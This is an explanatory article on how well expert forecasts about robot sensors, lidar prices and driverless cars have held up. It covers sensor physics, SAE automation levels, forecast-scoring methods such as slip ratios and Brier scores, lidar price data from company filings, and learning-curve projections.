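# The track record of expert forecasts about sensors and perception in robotics

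## The sensors, the levels of automation and how a forecast is scored

A robot that moves among people uses sensors, and software that turns their readings into a description of the scene, to work out what is around it. Since about 2010, engineers, company heads, officials and advisers have made public forecasts about both, mostly about cars. They predicted when lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) would become cheap, whether a car could drive itself with cameras as its only sensors, and when cars would run without drivers. Many of the dates they gave have passed and some of the predicted events have happened, so the forecasts can be compared with the results. For example, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its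 glitches* (2026).

Forecasts about sensors and perception are hard to compare with what happened. People have used "self-driving" to mean several different things, the price of one type of lidar is a poor guide to the price of another, and many well-known statements were too vague to be clearly wrong. Scoring the forecasts requires some knowledge of the sensors, fixed definitions and a little arithmetic.

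### What each sensor measures

A camera records incoming light as a grid of pixels, each with a brightness and colour. It is the sensor that can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, and it is cheap. A single image does not record distances, so software has to infer them from the apparent size of familiar objects, from how things shift between frames, or from the difference between two cameras' views. Cameras also need an external light source, and they work poorly at night and in direct sun, as the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes. Raindrops, grime and ice can also block the lens, so Waymo (2026) fits its cameras with cleaning systems.

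Lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. The distance is the echo time multiplied by the speed of light, then halved because the pulse travels out and back. An echo from a car 100 metres away returns after about two thirds of a microsecond. To place that car to within a centimetre, the electronics must resolve about 67 trillionths of a second. A unit that repeats this up to a million times a second in different directions produces a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture made of dots. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) describes the dots as "sparse but accurate". Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it. Waymo (2021) gave its lidar's range as up to 300 metres. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter the beam back early and weaken what gets through. Glass is also a problem because it does not reflect the pulse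 as other surfaces do, as *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) explains.

Radar uses radio waves, whose longer wavelength gets through bad weather much better. A moving object slightly changes the frequency of the echo, so radar measures speed directly, while the other two sensors usually need several readings. However, radar's resolution is coarse. Metal returns a strong signal, while wood is almost transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software.

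*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) tested these weaknesses by driving a white car towards a radar, a lidar and a camera from 20 metres away, in an indoor hall with artificial rain and fog. The radar returned many points from the car in every condition, but it also registered raindrops as objects, out to about 11 metres in heavy rain. The lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground when the hall was dry, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. A standard object detector, run on the camera images, had less confidence in fog until the car was close. In the dark it often missed the car altogether, although nearly half of its training data showed night scenes.

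The fog cut visibility to about 8 metres, the distances were short, and at night nothing lit the Audi except its own lamps. So the experiment is good evidence for the order in which the sensors degrade, but weak evidence about how a car would perform on a wet motorway.

Lidar can still be useful in bad weather, although *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review, rates it "poor" in those conditions, the same as the camera. In the tests in Sezgin and colleagues' hall, the lidar still returned thousands of points. In *RAF* (2026), a study of how to combine sensors in adverse weather, adding lidar to one camera-and-radar system raised its detection score from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because images degraded by rain can mislead the software. A degraded sensor can still be useful if the software can estimate how reliable its data is.

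The 2025 reviews rate the cost of lidar as "high" or "very high" and the cost of cameras as "low". In February 2026, Waymo described significant cost reductions across the lidar industry over the previous five years. Both can be true, because the reviews compare lidar with cameras, while Waymo compares it with earlier lidar. Forecasters often didn't say which comparison they meant by "affordable" lidar.

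### What the software does with the readings

Perception is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into a description of objects, free space and motion. In a car, it has to find fixed things (lane markings, signs, traffic lights) and moving ones (vehicles, pedestrians), and work out the car's own position and speed. Companies sometimes use the word for the sensors as well, but the distinction is useful because a sensor can deliver good data about a pedestrian whom the software then fails to recognise.

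Most developers of driverless cars combine several sensors, which is called sensor fusion. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2024) announced has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Waymo's earlier account shows how one sensor can correct another. If a camera detects a stop sign but the lidar readings at that spot show a flat shop window or the back of a bus, the software classifies the sign as a reflection or an advertisement. Perception also has to cover objects that no sensor currently detects. When a car disappears behind a lorry, the software keeps a record that the car may still be there and takes this into account before changing lanes.

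Approaches to sensing divide the work differently between sensor and software, which affects what a forecast is about. Lidar measures distance more or less directly, so a forecast of cheap lidar is largely about manufacturing. Camera-only driving (automated driving that senses the outside world with cameras and without lidar or radar) relies on software to recover distance and meaning from pixels, so a forecast of it is mostly about progress in machine learning. Someone who is good at one kind of forecast is not necessarily good at the other.

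### The levels of automation, and help from outside the car

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE is an engineering association whose committees write standards for the vehicle industry. J3016 sorts automation by who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

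| Level | Who does the driving | Who takes over in trouble | Limits of place, weather, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human, with help in steering or speed | Human | Yes |
| 2 | System steers and sets speed; human watches the road and supervises | Human | Yes |
| 3 | System | Human, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | None, wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

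Level 4 automation needs no human ready to take over within stated limits of place, weather and road type, which SAE calls the "operational design domain". If a component fails or the car is about to leave those limits, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, puts Waymo's cars at this level, which is the common view.

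Two features of the scheme make forecasts hard to score. First, the difficulty of reaching a level depends almost entirely on the system's operating limits. SAE International itself points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so a bare forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" was already true when it was made. It becomes a real forecast only when the speaker names the roads. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, so no test can establish it. A prototype with an employee ready to take the steering wheel is a Level 4 test vehicle if its maker intends the finished product to be Level 4. A company can therefore truthfully announce "Level 4 cars on public roads" years before it runs one without a safety driver.

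SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars in which no occupant is driving, and cars in which a system performs any part of the driving. "Driverless" is clearer because it means that a car runs on public roads with no human in the vehicle responsible for driving, which an observer can check by looking inside.

That test leaves out people outside the vehicle. In remote assistance, such a person supplies information the vehicle requests or suggests a path when it is stuck. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The system still does the driving. In remote driving, the distant person brakes and steers in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation.

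Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars, or fewer when counting only cars in use, since some will be parked or charging. Nobody could drive 43 cars at once, so the ratio supports Waymo's statement that the agents advise and do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that some US staff could also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, though Waymo told a senator that this had never happened outside training. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

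In 2026, the same Senate office asked seven companies how often their remote workers step in, and all seven refused to answer. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. People disagree about whether a service that uses such help counts as driverless, but anyone scoring a forecast fairly has to at least mention it.

### Turning a statement into a forecast

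A public statement can be scored once there is a written record of who made it, when they made it, exactly what they predicted, the date by which it should happen, and the resolution criterion, which is the stated test of whether the forecast came true.

In early 2015, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* reported that Louay Eldada, chief executive of the lidar startup Quanergy, was promising $100 lidar by 2018. The speaker and the date are clear, although "by 2018" could mean the first or last day of that year. A scorer should give every forecaster the charitable reading, which here is the last day. The criterion is harder to settle, because Eldada's words do not establish whether a $100 price on an order of a million units would count if nobody placed such an order, or whether a $100 sensor with a range of 30 metres would count when the article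 was about sensors for self-driving cars. A scorer has to choose the reading that the audience would most naturally have taken, before looking up what happened, and report the result under both readings where two are equally fair.

The meanings of terms also change. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "self driving car" at first suggested a family car that anybody could buy, but people now use it for a driverless taxi service. A forecaster who promised the family car in 2015 should not be scored as correct because the taxi service exists.

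Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating five different kinds of claim as one.

*A demonstration* proves that something worked at least once, in conditions the demonstrator chose. Before 2015, Nissan was giving rides in a Leaf that could drive itself on highways at up to 80 mph. At the Las Vegas electronics show in January 2015, a BMW parked itself using six lidars. Neither car was for sale in that form.

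*A price* can't be interpreted without knowing the product, the quantity, and whether anyone has paid it. The lidar maker Velodyne sold its 64-beam unit for about $80,000 and later a 16-beam unit for $8,000, which Mobility Engineering Technology described as a tenfold fall in seven years. The price per beam fell from $1,250 to $500, a factor of two and a half. In the same months, the component maker Osram announced plans for a lidar at $150 to $200, but it was a simple device to help with automatic braking, and the price depended on mass production that had not begun.

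*A product on sale* is one that customers can order and receive. A car with lidar may well be Level 2, with a human supervising throughout, so having lidar does not show how the car uses it.

*A driverless service in one place* carries members of the public in a named area with no human driver on board. A service that runs at a heavy loss still qualifies.

Scoring a forecast of *widespread use* requires a total to compare the use against. By February 2026 Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is many taxi rides, but Waymo provided them with 3,000 vehicles in a country that has hundreds of millions. A forecast that most new cars would drive themselves has not yet come true.

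These can be years, sometimes decades, apart. The usual mistake is to treat evidence for an easier kind of claim as evidence for a harder one, and so to report a good demonstration as a nearly finished product. Brooks similarly argues that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that people who conflate them assume the speeds are the same.

### How late is late?

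Calling a forecast wrong is crude, because a service that opens two months after the promised date is a very different failure from one that never opens. The slip ratio measures the difference. It is the time an event actually took, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time the forecaster allowed:

slip ratio = (date of event − date of forecast) ÷ (due date − date of forecast)

Suppose that in January 2016 the head of an imaginary company says its driverless taxis will carry the public in a certain city within three years, and they first do so in July 2022. The forecaster allowed 3 years and the event took 6.5, so the slip ratio is 6.5 ÷ 3, or about 2.2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than expected, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

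On the same day, the same person also says that half of all new cars will be driverless by January 2020. As of December 2026 this has not happened, so it is an open forecast, and only a lower bound on its slip ratio is known. The forecaster allowed 4 years and almost 11 have passed, so the ratio is at least 2.7, and this bound rises slightly each month that the event doesn't happen.

Open forecasts are a nuisance and it is tempting to drop them. That would be a bad mistake, because the ones still open long after their due date are the worst misses. Imagine five forecasts with ratios of 0.9, 1.4, 2.2, at least 2.7 and at least 3.0. Without the two open ones the average is 1.5, which looks like ordinary lateness. With them, the average is at least 2.0 and nobody can tell how much more. The median is a better summary here. It is 2.2, and it will stay 2.2 whatever happens to the open forecasts,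 since both already lie above it. (A forecast that is open because its due date lies in the future is another matter. Its lower bound is below 1 and tells us almost nothing yet.)

Under this ratio, short forecasts score worse than long ones for the same delay. A six-month forecast scores 3 if the result takes eighteen months, while a ten-year forecast that is also twelve months late scores 1.1. This seems partly right, since someone forecasting six months ahead ought to know more, but it helps to give the delay in years as well.

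### Scoring probabilities

A few forecasters attach a probability to what they say, and then the Brier score applies. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a city has no driverless taxis by a certain date, someone who gave them a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and someone who gave them a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

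Squaring the difference gives forecasters who care about their score a reason to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Calculus shows that this is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

One result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A perfectly calibrated person who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten and score 0.81 on that forecast, but will average 0.09 over many forecasts. Having more forecasts helps less if they all concern the same thing. Twenty executives who each expected driverless cars by 2020 did not provide twenty independent tests, because whatever held one company back probably held back the others.

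Most statements about lidar and driverless cars include no probability. Companies say that something "will" happen. A Brier score would depend on whether the scorer translated "will" as, say, 90% or 95%, so it is safer to record a hit or a miss, with the slip ratio. Still, "will" surely means more than 50%, so a flat "will" that fails would have scored worse than 0.25 on any sensible translation. "Could be on sale by 2020" cannot be wrong, so it should get no credit if the product does go on sale by then. Statements that begin "We aim to" are goals. They belong in the record because investors and journalists often hear them as forecasts, but a scorer should keep them in a separate column.

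Sceptics tend instead to forecast that something will not happen before a certain year. Brooks labels his own forecasts of this kind "NET", for "no earlier than". Such a forecast is wrong if the event happens before that year and right otherwise, even if the event never happens. It doesn't estimate when the event will happen, so a slip ratio computed from it would measure a claim the forecaster never made. If the forecast includes a probability, it can be scored in the usual way, because 90% for "not before 2021" is the same forecast as 10% for "by the end of 2020" and gets the same Brier score. Without a probability, it can only be marked right or wrong, and what matters is how risky it was. "Not before next year" carries almost no risk, while a sceptic who said "not for thirty years" in 2015 took a real one. Events can refute a forecast of "never" but cannot confirm it.

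### Which forecasts get collected

Scoring forecasts is useless if the list is skewed, and most lists are. People remember a famous executive's failed promise and reprint it every year, but hardly anybody writes about an engineer who correctly predicted in 2016 what a sensor would cost in 2021.

Collecting forecasts selectively can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose experts made 100 forecasts and got 50 right. If later writers find 80% of the misses and 10% of the hits, they have 40 misses and 5 hits. They conclude that experts are wrong 89% of the time, even though they copied every forecast correctly and checked every outcome. When forecasters or their employers compile the list and mainly remember the hits, the error rate can look too low instead.

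The remedy is to fix the list of predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Brooks published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, has not changed its original text since, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Brooks nearly included a prediction that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out for lack of expertise. Because that choice came before the outcome, it could not have favoured the predictions that came true. Brooks marks the results personally and has some room for judgement, including a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that turn out to rest on undisclosed human help. Readers who think the marking is too kind can redo it, because the predictions are printed next to the verdicts.

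Lists like that are rare. Most surviving forecasts from the 2010s come from press reports, conference talks and company announcements, collected after the forecast dates had passed. They can show that a particular person was wrong and by how much. They can also show whether the wrong forecasts tended to be too early or too late, at least among those prominent enough to be reported. Nobody recorded what all the experts thought, so these sources can't be used to calculate the share who were wrong.

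## Lidar prices, promised and paid

Price forecasts are the easiest part of the record to check, because publicly traded lidar companies publish their revenue and usually the number of units they ship. In 2015, the lidar on the roof of a self-driving test car cost $75,000 to $80,000. In autumn 2026, the average unit from Hesai, the Chinese company that leads the market, sold for about $200. Several people in the industry had forecast a fall on that scale, but nearly all expected it years too early, and most wrongly expected their own company to bring it about.

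### What the money pays for

The main parts of a lidar are lasers, detectors, timing chips and a mechanism that steers the beam. The maker also has to align the optics and test the finished unit, which must survive years of heat, cold and vibration on a car.

Labour was the main cost of the early units. Wolfgang Juchmann, then Velodyne's director of sales and marketing, told Mobility Engineering Technology in 2015 that the components didn't make lidar inherently expensive, but that building the scanners took an inordinate amount of manual work. Each of the 64 lasers in a 64-beam unit has to line up with a detector. About 60 people worked at Velodyne's headquarters and plant, and the company had sold roughly a thousand lidars. At that volume it makes no sense to automate the work or design a special chip. If a chip cost a hypothetical $20 million to design, it would add $20,000 to the cost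 of each sensor in a run of a thousand, but only $20 in a run of a million.

Higher sales volume pays for integration, which then reduces parts and labour. 智通财经's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026), a news report on research by the consultancy Sigmaintell, describes the main steps. Makers have moved hundreds of separate components onto a few chips of their own design. Many use lasers that emit light from the face of a chip, so a factory can make a whole aligned array at once. The matching detectors, which can register a single photon, are made on ordinary silicon production lines. Lidars that work at a longer wavelength, 1,550 nanometres, need indium gallium arsenide detectors, which cost far more. Integration also makes extra beams cheap, whereas adding them with separate components required proportionally more hardware.

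Velodyne's old lidar units spun the whole head to aim the lasers, but most car units now keep the lasers still and sweep the beam with a small mirror. Strictly speaking, "solid-state" lidar has no moving parts, and most early price forecasts were about this type.

Testing is harder to make cheaper. The China Automotive News article *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026) quotes Zhang Ruifeng, head of a regional industry alliance, warning that companies under price pressure cut quality control and testing first. A carmaker had just recalled cars because a fault in a supplier's process might have damaged a power chip inside the lidar.

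A lidar's selling price also has to cover the cost of engineers. In an example from 雷峰网's *激光雷达战火为何烧向自研芯片？*, a lidar that costs RMB 800 to make sells for more than RMB 1,000 because the big makers employ hundreds of developers. A contract manufacturer that bought the chips from suppliers might add a fee of only RMB 50.

### The forecasts

Carmakers named the price they wanted long before anyone could meet it. Juchmann said in 2015 that they would like to pay $100 to $200 for Velodyne's $8,000 sensor. Roe (2015) reports in *Affordable LiDAR Technology* that by December, Velodyne's automotive sales manager said customers wanted a price "below $100" and described that figure as a sort of roadmap. The goal had no date, so it could not be proved wrong.

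Quanergy's Louay Eldada did give dates, but they slipped. He had promised $100 lidar by 2018, but by December 2015 he was forecasting a price below $100 in five years, or by the end of 2020. A July 2017 report on his plans by SPIE, the optics society, still included a $100 sensor but gave no date for it. Quanergy's $250 sensor was also delayed. In December 2015 it was due for release in a month. By mid-2016 the company was trying to get it to carmakers in 2017, according to Ackerman's *Israeli Startup Innoviz Promises $100 Solid-State Automotive Lidar by 2018*. In 2017, $250 was the price "in large quantities".

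The lowest figures come from December 2016. Yvkoff (2016) reported in *Velodyne’s Cheap New Solid-State Lidar Could Redefine the Self-Driving Car Game* that Velodyne could supply a solid-state "subsystem", which is not a whole sensor, for under $50. Alex Lidow, whose company sold chips to the lidar makers, expected the price to reach $10 before long. He also wrongly predicted that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and lidar's best-known critic, would give in and adopt it in 2017.

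Around 2020 the prices went up and the products became more definite. In 2019 Luminar, an American startup, was quoting $500 to $1,000 depending on the version. Davies's *Luminar announces low-cost automobile Lidar* reported that the company's founder, Austin Russell, did not expect production cars with the sensor before 2022 or 2023. Velodyne announced two cheap sensors in 2020. Gardner Web's *Velodyne Readies $100 Lidar* put the range of the $100 Velabit at half that of a top-end unit. SAE Media's *Velodyne Preps for Volume Lidar* priced the better sensor, the Velarray H800, at under $500. Electronic Design gave 2021 as the year for mass production and included a rival forecast from Ouster. SAE's *OpSys Tech Readies New Solid-state Lidar for 2023* (2021) described a smaller firm's planned sensor.

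The latest American forecasts appear in FleetOwner's *Lidar costs for autonomous trucks are dropping fast* (2025) and Autoline's *$200 Lidar And Headed to $100* (2026).

| Forecast made | Speaker or company | Price | Performance class | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Eldada, Quanergy | $100 | Solid-state, for self-driving cars | By 2018 |
| Dec 2015 | Velodyne sales manager | Below $100 | Car lidar, no range stated | No date (customers' wish) |
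| Dec 2015 | Eldada, Quanergy | Below $100 | Solid-state | Within five years |
| Mid-2016 | Quanergy | $250 | Solid-state | 2017 |
| Mid-2016 | Innoviz | $100 | Solid-state, to outperform the lidars of the day | 2018 |
| Dec 2016 | Velodyne | Under $50 | Solid-state subsystem | No date |
| Dec 2016 | Lidow, chip supplier | $10 | Not stated | "Before long" |
| July 2017 | Eldada, Quanergy | $100 | Solid-state | No date |
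| 2019 | Luminar | $500 to $1,000 | Long range | In cars in 2022 or 2023 |
| Jan 2020 | Velodyne (Velabit) | $100 | About 100 m, view of 60° by 10° | Unclear |
| Nov 2020 | Velodyne (H800) | Under $500 | Fits behind the windscreen, mainly for driver assistance | Mass production in 2021 |
| Late 2020 | Ouster | $600, later models under $100 | Over 200 m, even on dark surfaces | No date |
| Nov 2021 | OpSys | Under $200 | Solid-state module | 2023 |
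| Late 2024 | Hesai | Under $200 | Long range | 2025 |
| 2025 | Luminar (Halo) | $500 | Long range | 2026 |
| Sept 2025 | Glen De Vos, MicroVision | $300; $200 or less for corner units | About 220 m; 30 to 50 m for corner units | 2028 |
| Jan 2026 | De Vos, MicroVision | $200, perhaps half that later | Solid-state | 2029 |

De Vos made the two forecasts less than four months apart, in September and January. The $200 solid-state unit in the January forecast is probably the short-range corner sensor in the September one, given the price and design. If so, its forecast date slipped by a year between the two.

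### What buyers paid

Hesai (禾赛科技) shipped 729,673 lidars in the third quarter of 2026 and took in RMB 977.8 million ($145.8 million) from its lidar business, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That is an average of RMB 1,340 ($200) per lidar shipped.

Dividing revenue by units also works for earlier years, when almost all of Hesai's revenue came from lidar. Hesai (2024) reported $76.9 million on 134,208 units for the third quarter of 2024, an average of $573. Hesai (2025) reported $111.7 million on 441,398 units a year later, an average of $253. The average fell by more than half in that year and by about a fifth, in dollars, in the next.

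The $200 figure averages car lidars with more expensive robot lidars. Of the 729,673 units, 638,055 went into cars and 91,618 into what Hesai counts as robots. 邱 (2026), in *禾赛科技樊鹏：收入结构转向多元 物理AI打开激光雷达新空间*, lists robotaxis among the customers for the robot units. Hesai's finance chief, Fan Peng, said that robot lidar and the company's other robot products together brought in more than half of all revenue, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. Half of the RMB 1,068.3 million total is about 534 million. The other robot products accounted for 90.5 million, which leaves at least 443.6 million for robot lidar, or at least RMB 4,840 (about $720) a unit. The car units brought in at most 534 million, or at most RMB 837 (about $125) each on average.

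The $125 average covers two kinds of sensor. A long-range unit faces forward and detects objects at motorway distances, while cheaper short-range units cover the blind spots, and some cars carry several. A change in the mix can move the average even if prices stay the same. Hesai's overall average price rose by about 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Fan explained that prices for the same car models had roughly stabilised, while the cheapest products had become a smaller share of sales.

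Other prices for car lidars are similar or somewhat higher. Luo Zhongliang, a vice-president of the Chinese carmaker BYD, put the price of a lidar at about RMB 1,000 ($150) in 2026, down from about $1,500 five years earlier, according to 江瀚视野 (2026), in *比亚迪：千元级激光雷达具备普及条件，智驾标配时代要来了？*. Executives from Geely, another Chinese carmaker, told FleetOwner in 2025 that a long-range unit cost $150 to $200. Seyond, which makes higher-performance sensors, charged an average of $443 for its car products in 2025, down from $662 the year before, according to 刘 (2026), in *激光雷达半年考“交卷*.

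Lidar makers have large orders at these prices, but it is unclear whether the prices are sustainable. Hesai offers good evidence that they are, since its lidar business made an operating profit of RMB 145.5 million in the quarter. But RoboSense, a competitor, sold 719,200 lidars in the first half of the year and lost RMB 160 million. Some of the fall in prices probably reflects carmakers pressing suppliers for lower prices, and might partly reverse if the weaker suppliers left the market.

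No published price for a long-range car lidar is below $100. If Hesai's car units average at most $125 and its short-range units are cheaper than the rest, some of the short-range units may well sell for less than $100, but the accounts do not report them separately. The $100 forecasts of 2015 and 2016 were about a sensor able to guide a self-driving car, and for that sensor they remain open.

### How late the forecasts were

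The slip ratios below count a price forecast as fulfilled once *any* maker sold a suitable car lidar at that price. This is generous, since most speakers meant their own product. Each forecast is again due on the last day of its target year. For forecasts of $200 and $250, the ratios use mid-2025 as the fulfillment date, because Hesai's ATX, a long-range unit, went into mass production that year at $200, according to Nikkei Asia's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong with USD 200 model*.

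| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanergy, early 2015: $100 by 2018 | 4.0 | Over 11.9, still open | At least 3.0 |
| Quanergy, Dec 2015: below $100 in five years | 5.0 | 11.0, still open | At least 2.2 |
| Quanergy, mid-2016: $250 in 2017 | 1.4 | About 9 | About 6 |
| Innoviz, mid-2016: $100 in 2018 | 2.4 | 10.3, still open | At least 4.3 |
| Luminar, 2019: up to $1,000, in cars by 2023 | 4.5 | At most 5.2 | At most 1.2 |
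| Velodyne, Nov 2020: under $500 in 2021 | 1.1 | About 4 | 3 to 4 |
| OpSys, Nov 2021: under $200 in 2023 | 2.2 | About 3.7 | About 1.7 |
| Hesai, late 2024: under $200 in 2025 | 1.1 | At most 1.1 | At most 1 |

The median ratio is at least 2.6. Three of the eight forecasts come from Quanergy, so this figure can't be generalized to the whole profession. It is fairly insensitive to how strictly the criterion is applied, though. Even if Hesai's $125 were accepted as close enough to $100, Eldada's first forecast would still have a ratio of 2.9.

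Luminar's forecast does well partly because it was modest. It would score a little worse, with a ratio of about 1.4, if judged by the company's own Iris sensor, which was entering production for Volvo at an estimated $1,000 in September 2025. The deadline for Luminar's Halo forecast is the end of December 2026, and MicroVision has since acquired the company. Hesai's successful forecast was the least risky of the eight, because the company was forecasting about a year ahead for a sensor it was preparing to manufacture.

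### The claim that lidar would stay too expensive

Musk said in 2019 that "anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed", and Nikkei Asia reports that he and other critics considered the technology too expensive to be commercially viable. The remark gives no price or date, so it has no slip ratio. 董 (2026), in *出货大涨，利润下滑，激光雷达龙头豪赌物理AI新故事*, reports that 22.3% of new passenger cars in China had lidar in September 2026, including a model that sells for around RMB 80,000 (about $12,000). Lidar was by then viable even in cars that cheap, so the criticism was wrong as a lasting claim about cost.

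Musk's description of lidar as expensive was reasonable in 2019, when a unit cost a carmaker well over $1,000. He also argued that cars do not need lidar at any price, which is a separate claim about perception software. For mainstream family cars in China, priced at RMB 100,000 to 200,000, carmakers still weigh whether lidar is worth another RMB 1,000 when the cars already have cameras.

Writers on both sides have confused matters by mixing classes of product. The Nikkei Asia article attributes lidar's limited adoption to a typical price of over $10,000, in a year when Hesai's average price was about $250. The higher price fits the old spinning units, but carmakers could by then choose cheaper lidars.

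Phil Amsrud, an analyst at IHS Markit, made a better sceptical forecast. When Velodyne announced its $500 sensor, Amsrud told SAE Media that $500 was still very expensive for a car part and would not make "a big dent" in Level 2 cars. Amsrud thought such sensors would probably go mostly to robotaxis and shuttles. The forecast about price looks about right. Hesai shipped 129,913 car units in the third quarter of 2024, when its average price was $573, and nearly five times as many two years later at a much lower price. But Amsrud was wrong about the main market, which was already driver assistance at the higher price, since those 129,913 units made up 97% of Hesai's shipments.

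### Learning curves

Eldada and the others mostly reasoned from designs. They had a chip or a layout in mind and estimated what it ought to cost in quantity. A learning curve starts from production instead. It is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*x* ÷ *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units ever made, *C* is the cost of a unit at that point, and *C*₀ and *x*₀ are the starting values. The exponent *b* sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the fraction saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

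By early 2015, Velodyne had sold about a thousand lidars. Sigmaintell counts 3.8 million lidars fitted to cars worldwide in 2025 and over 3.3 million in the first half of 2026. With earlier years and robots added, 10 million is a plausible total for mid-2026. By this rough estimate, cumulative production grew by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings.

The estimated learning rate depends on the starting product. From the $80,000 unit, the price fell to $200, a factor of 400 or 8.6 halvings, so *b* is 8.6 ÷ 13.3 = 0.65 and the learning rate is 36%. From the 16-beam unit at $8,000, the price fell by a factor of 40, so *b* is 0.40 and the rate is 24%. A total of 15 million units instead of 10 million would lower both rates by only about one percentage point. The estimate also includes changes in profit margins because it uses prices instead of costs.

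With this formula one can work out what the forecasts of 2015 implied. To bring the $8,000 sensor down to $100, the industry would have needed about 5 million units in total at a learning rate of 30%, and about 800 million at a rate of 20%. Eldada's date of 2018 therefore required a company or an industry that had sold about a thousand lidars in eight years to sell millions in the next four, even on a steep curve. The total seems to have passed 5 million only around 2025. (A radically cheaper design could in principle have jumped off the curve, and that was Quanergy's bet.)

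The same arithmetic gives a forecast of when the average price will halve. From $200 at 10 million units, halving takes about 29 million units at the steep rate and about 56 million at the shallow one. If annual volume stays at the 7.2 million units Sigmaintell expects for 2026, the average price would reach $100 in early 2029 at the steep rate or at the end of 2032 at the shallow one. Growth in volume would make both dates earlier, and a change in the mix of products could make them earlier or later.

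Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested such curves on cost and production data for 62 other technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted six formulas to the earlier part of each series, used each to forecast the later part, and compared the errors. The learning curve was the most accurate. A simpler rule, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate, because production tends to grow exponentially and so doubles at fairly regular intervals.

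Farmer and François Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), asked how wide the error bars should be for the simpler rule. Using data on 53 technologies, they modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward trend. In the basic model, the variance of the forecast error grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ² ÷ *m*, where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. The second term arises because the trend has to be estimated from that data. For a forecast ten years ahead, the expression equals 12.5 with forty years of data and 30 with five. Lidar in 2015 had about eight years of prices, mainly from one company and for different products, so a realistic range would have been very wide.

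Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts from models of this kind, fitted to past data, with forecasts from structured interviews with experts. They checked both against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models did better overall, but both methods underestimated the fall in costs for almost all of the technologies.

The energy experts were too pessimistic about cost and the lidar executives too optimistic, so experts don't always expect cheap technology too soon. The energy experts were answering researchers' questions about industries with long production records, while the lidar executives were describing their own future products to customers and journalists. The comparison can't separate the effect of having something to sell from the effect of having so little data.

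### Where the volume came from

The executives had good reasons for predicting, correctly, that prices would fall. Juchmann pointed out that nothing in the parts list was inherently expensive, and recalled that car radar had cost $10,000 about ten years earlier. Both arguments concerned what lidar would cost if carmakers bought millions. Yvkoff's article described a catch-22 in which low costs require large volumes, which in turn require low prices. One calculation in the article put lidar at $8 or $9 a unit if all of the 100 million vehicles built each year carried three or four of them. That may be true, but knowledge of lasers doesn't help much with estimating when carmakers will place the orders.

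Chinese carmakers started buying lidars while the sensors still cost several hundred dollars, which gave lidar makers enough volume to justify developing their own chips and automated production lines. In the first half of 2026, about 3.3 million lidars were fitted to cars worldwide, and about 2.48 million of them, roughly three quarters, went into cars in China. Hesai, Huawei, Seyond and RoboSense supplied more than 95% of the lidars fitted in China. (The 智通财经 headline gives the 95% as a share of the world market, but the figures in the article are for China.)

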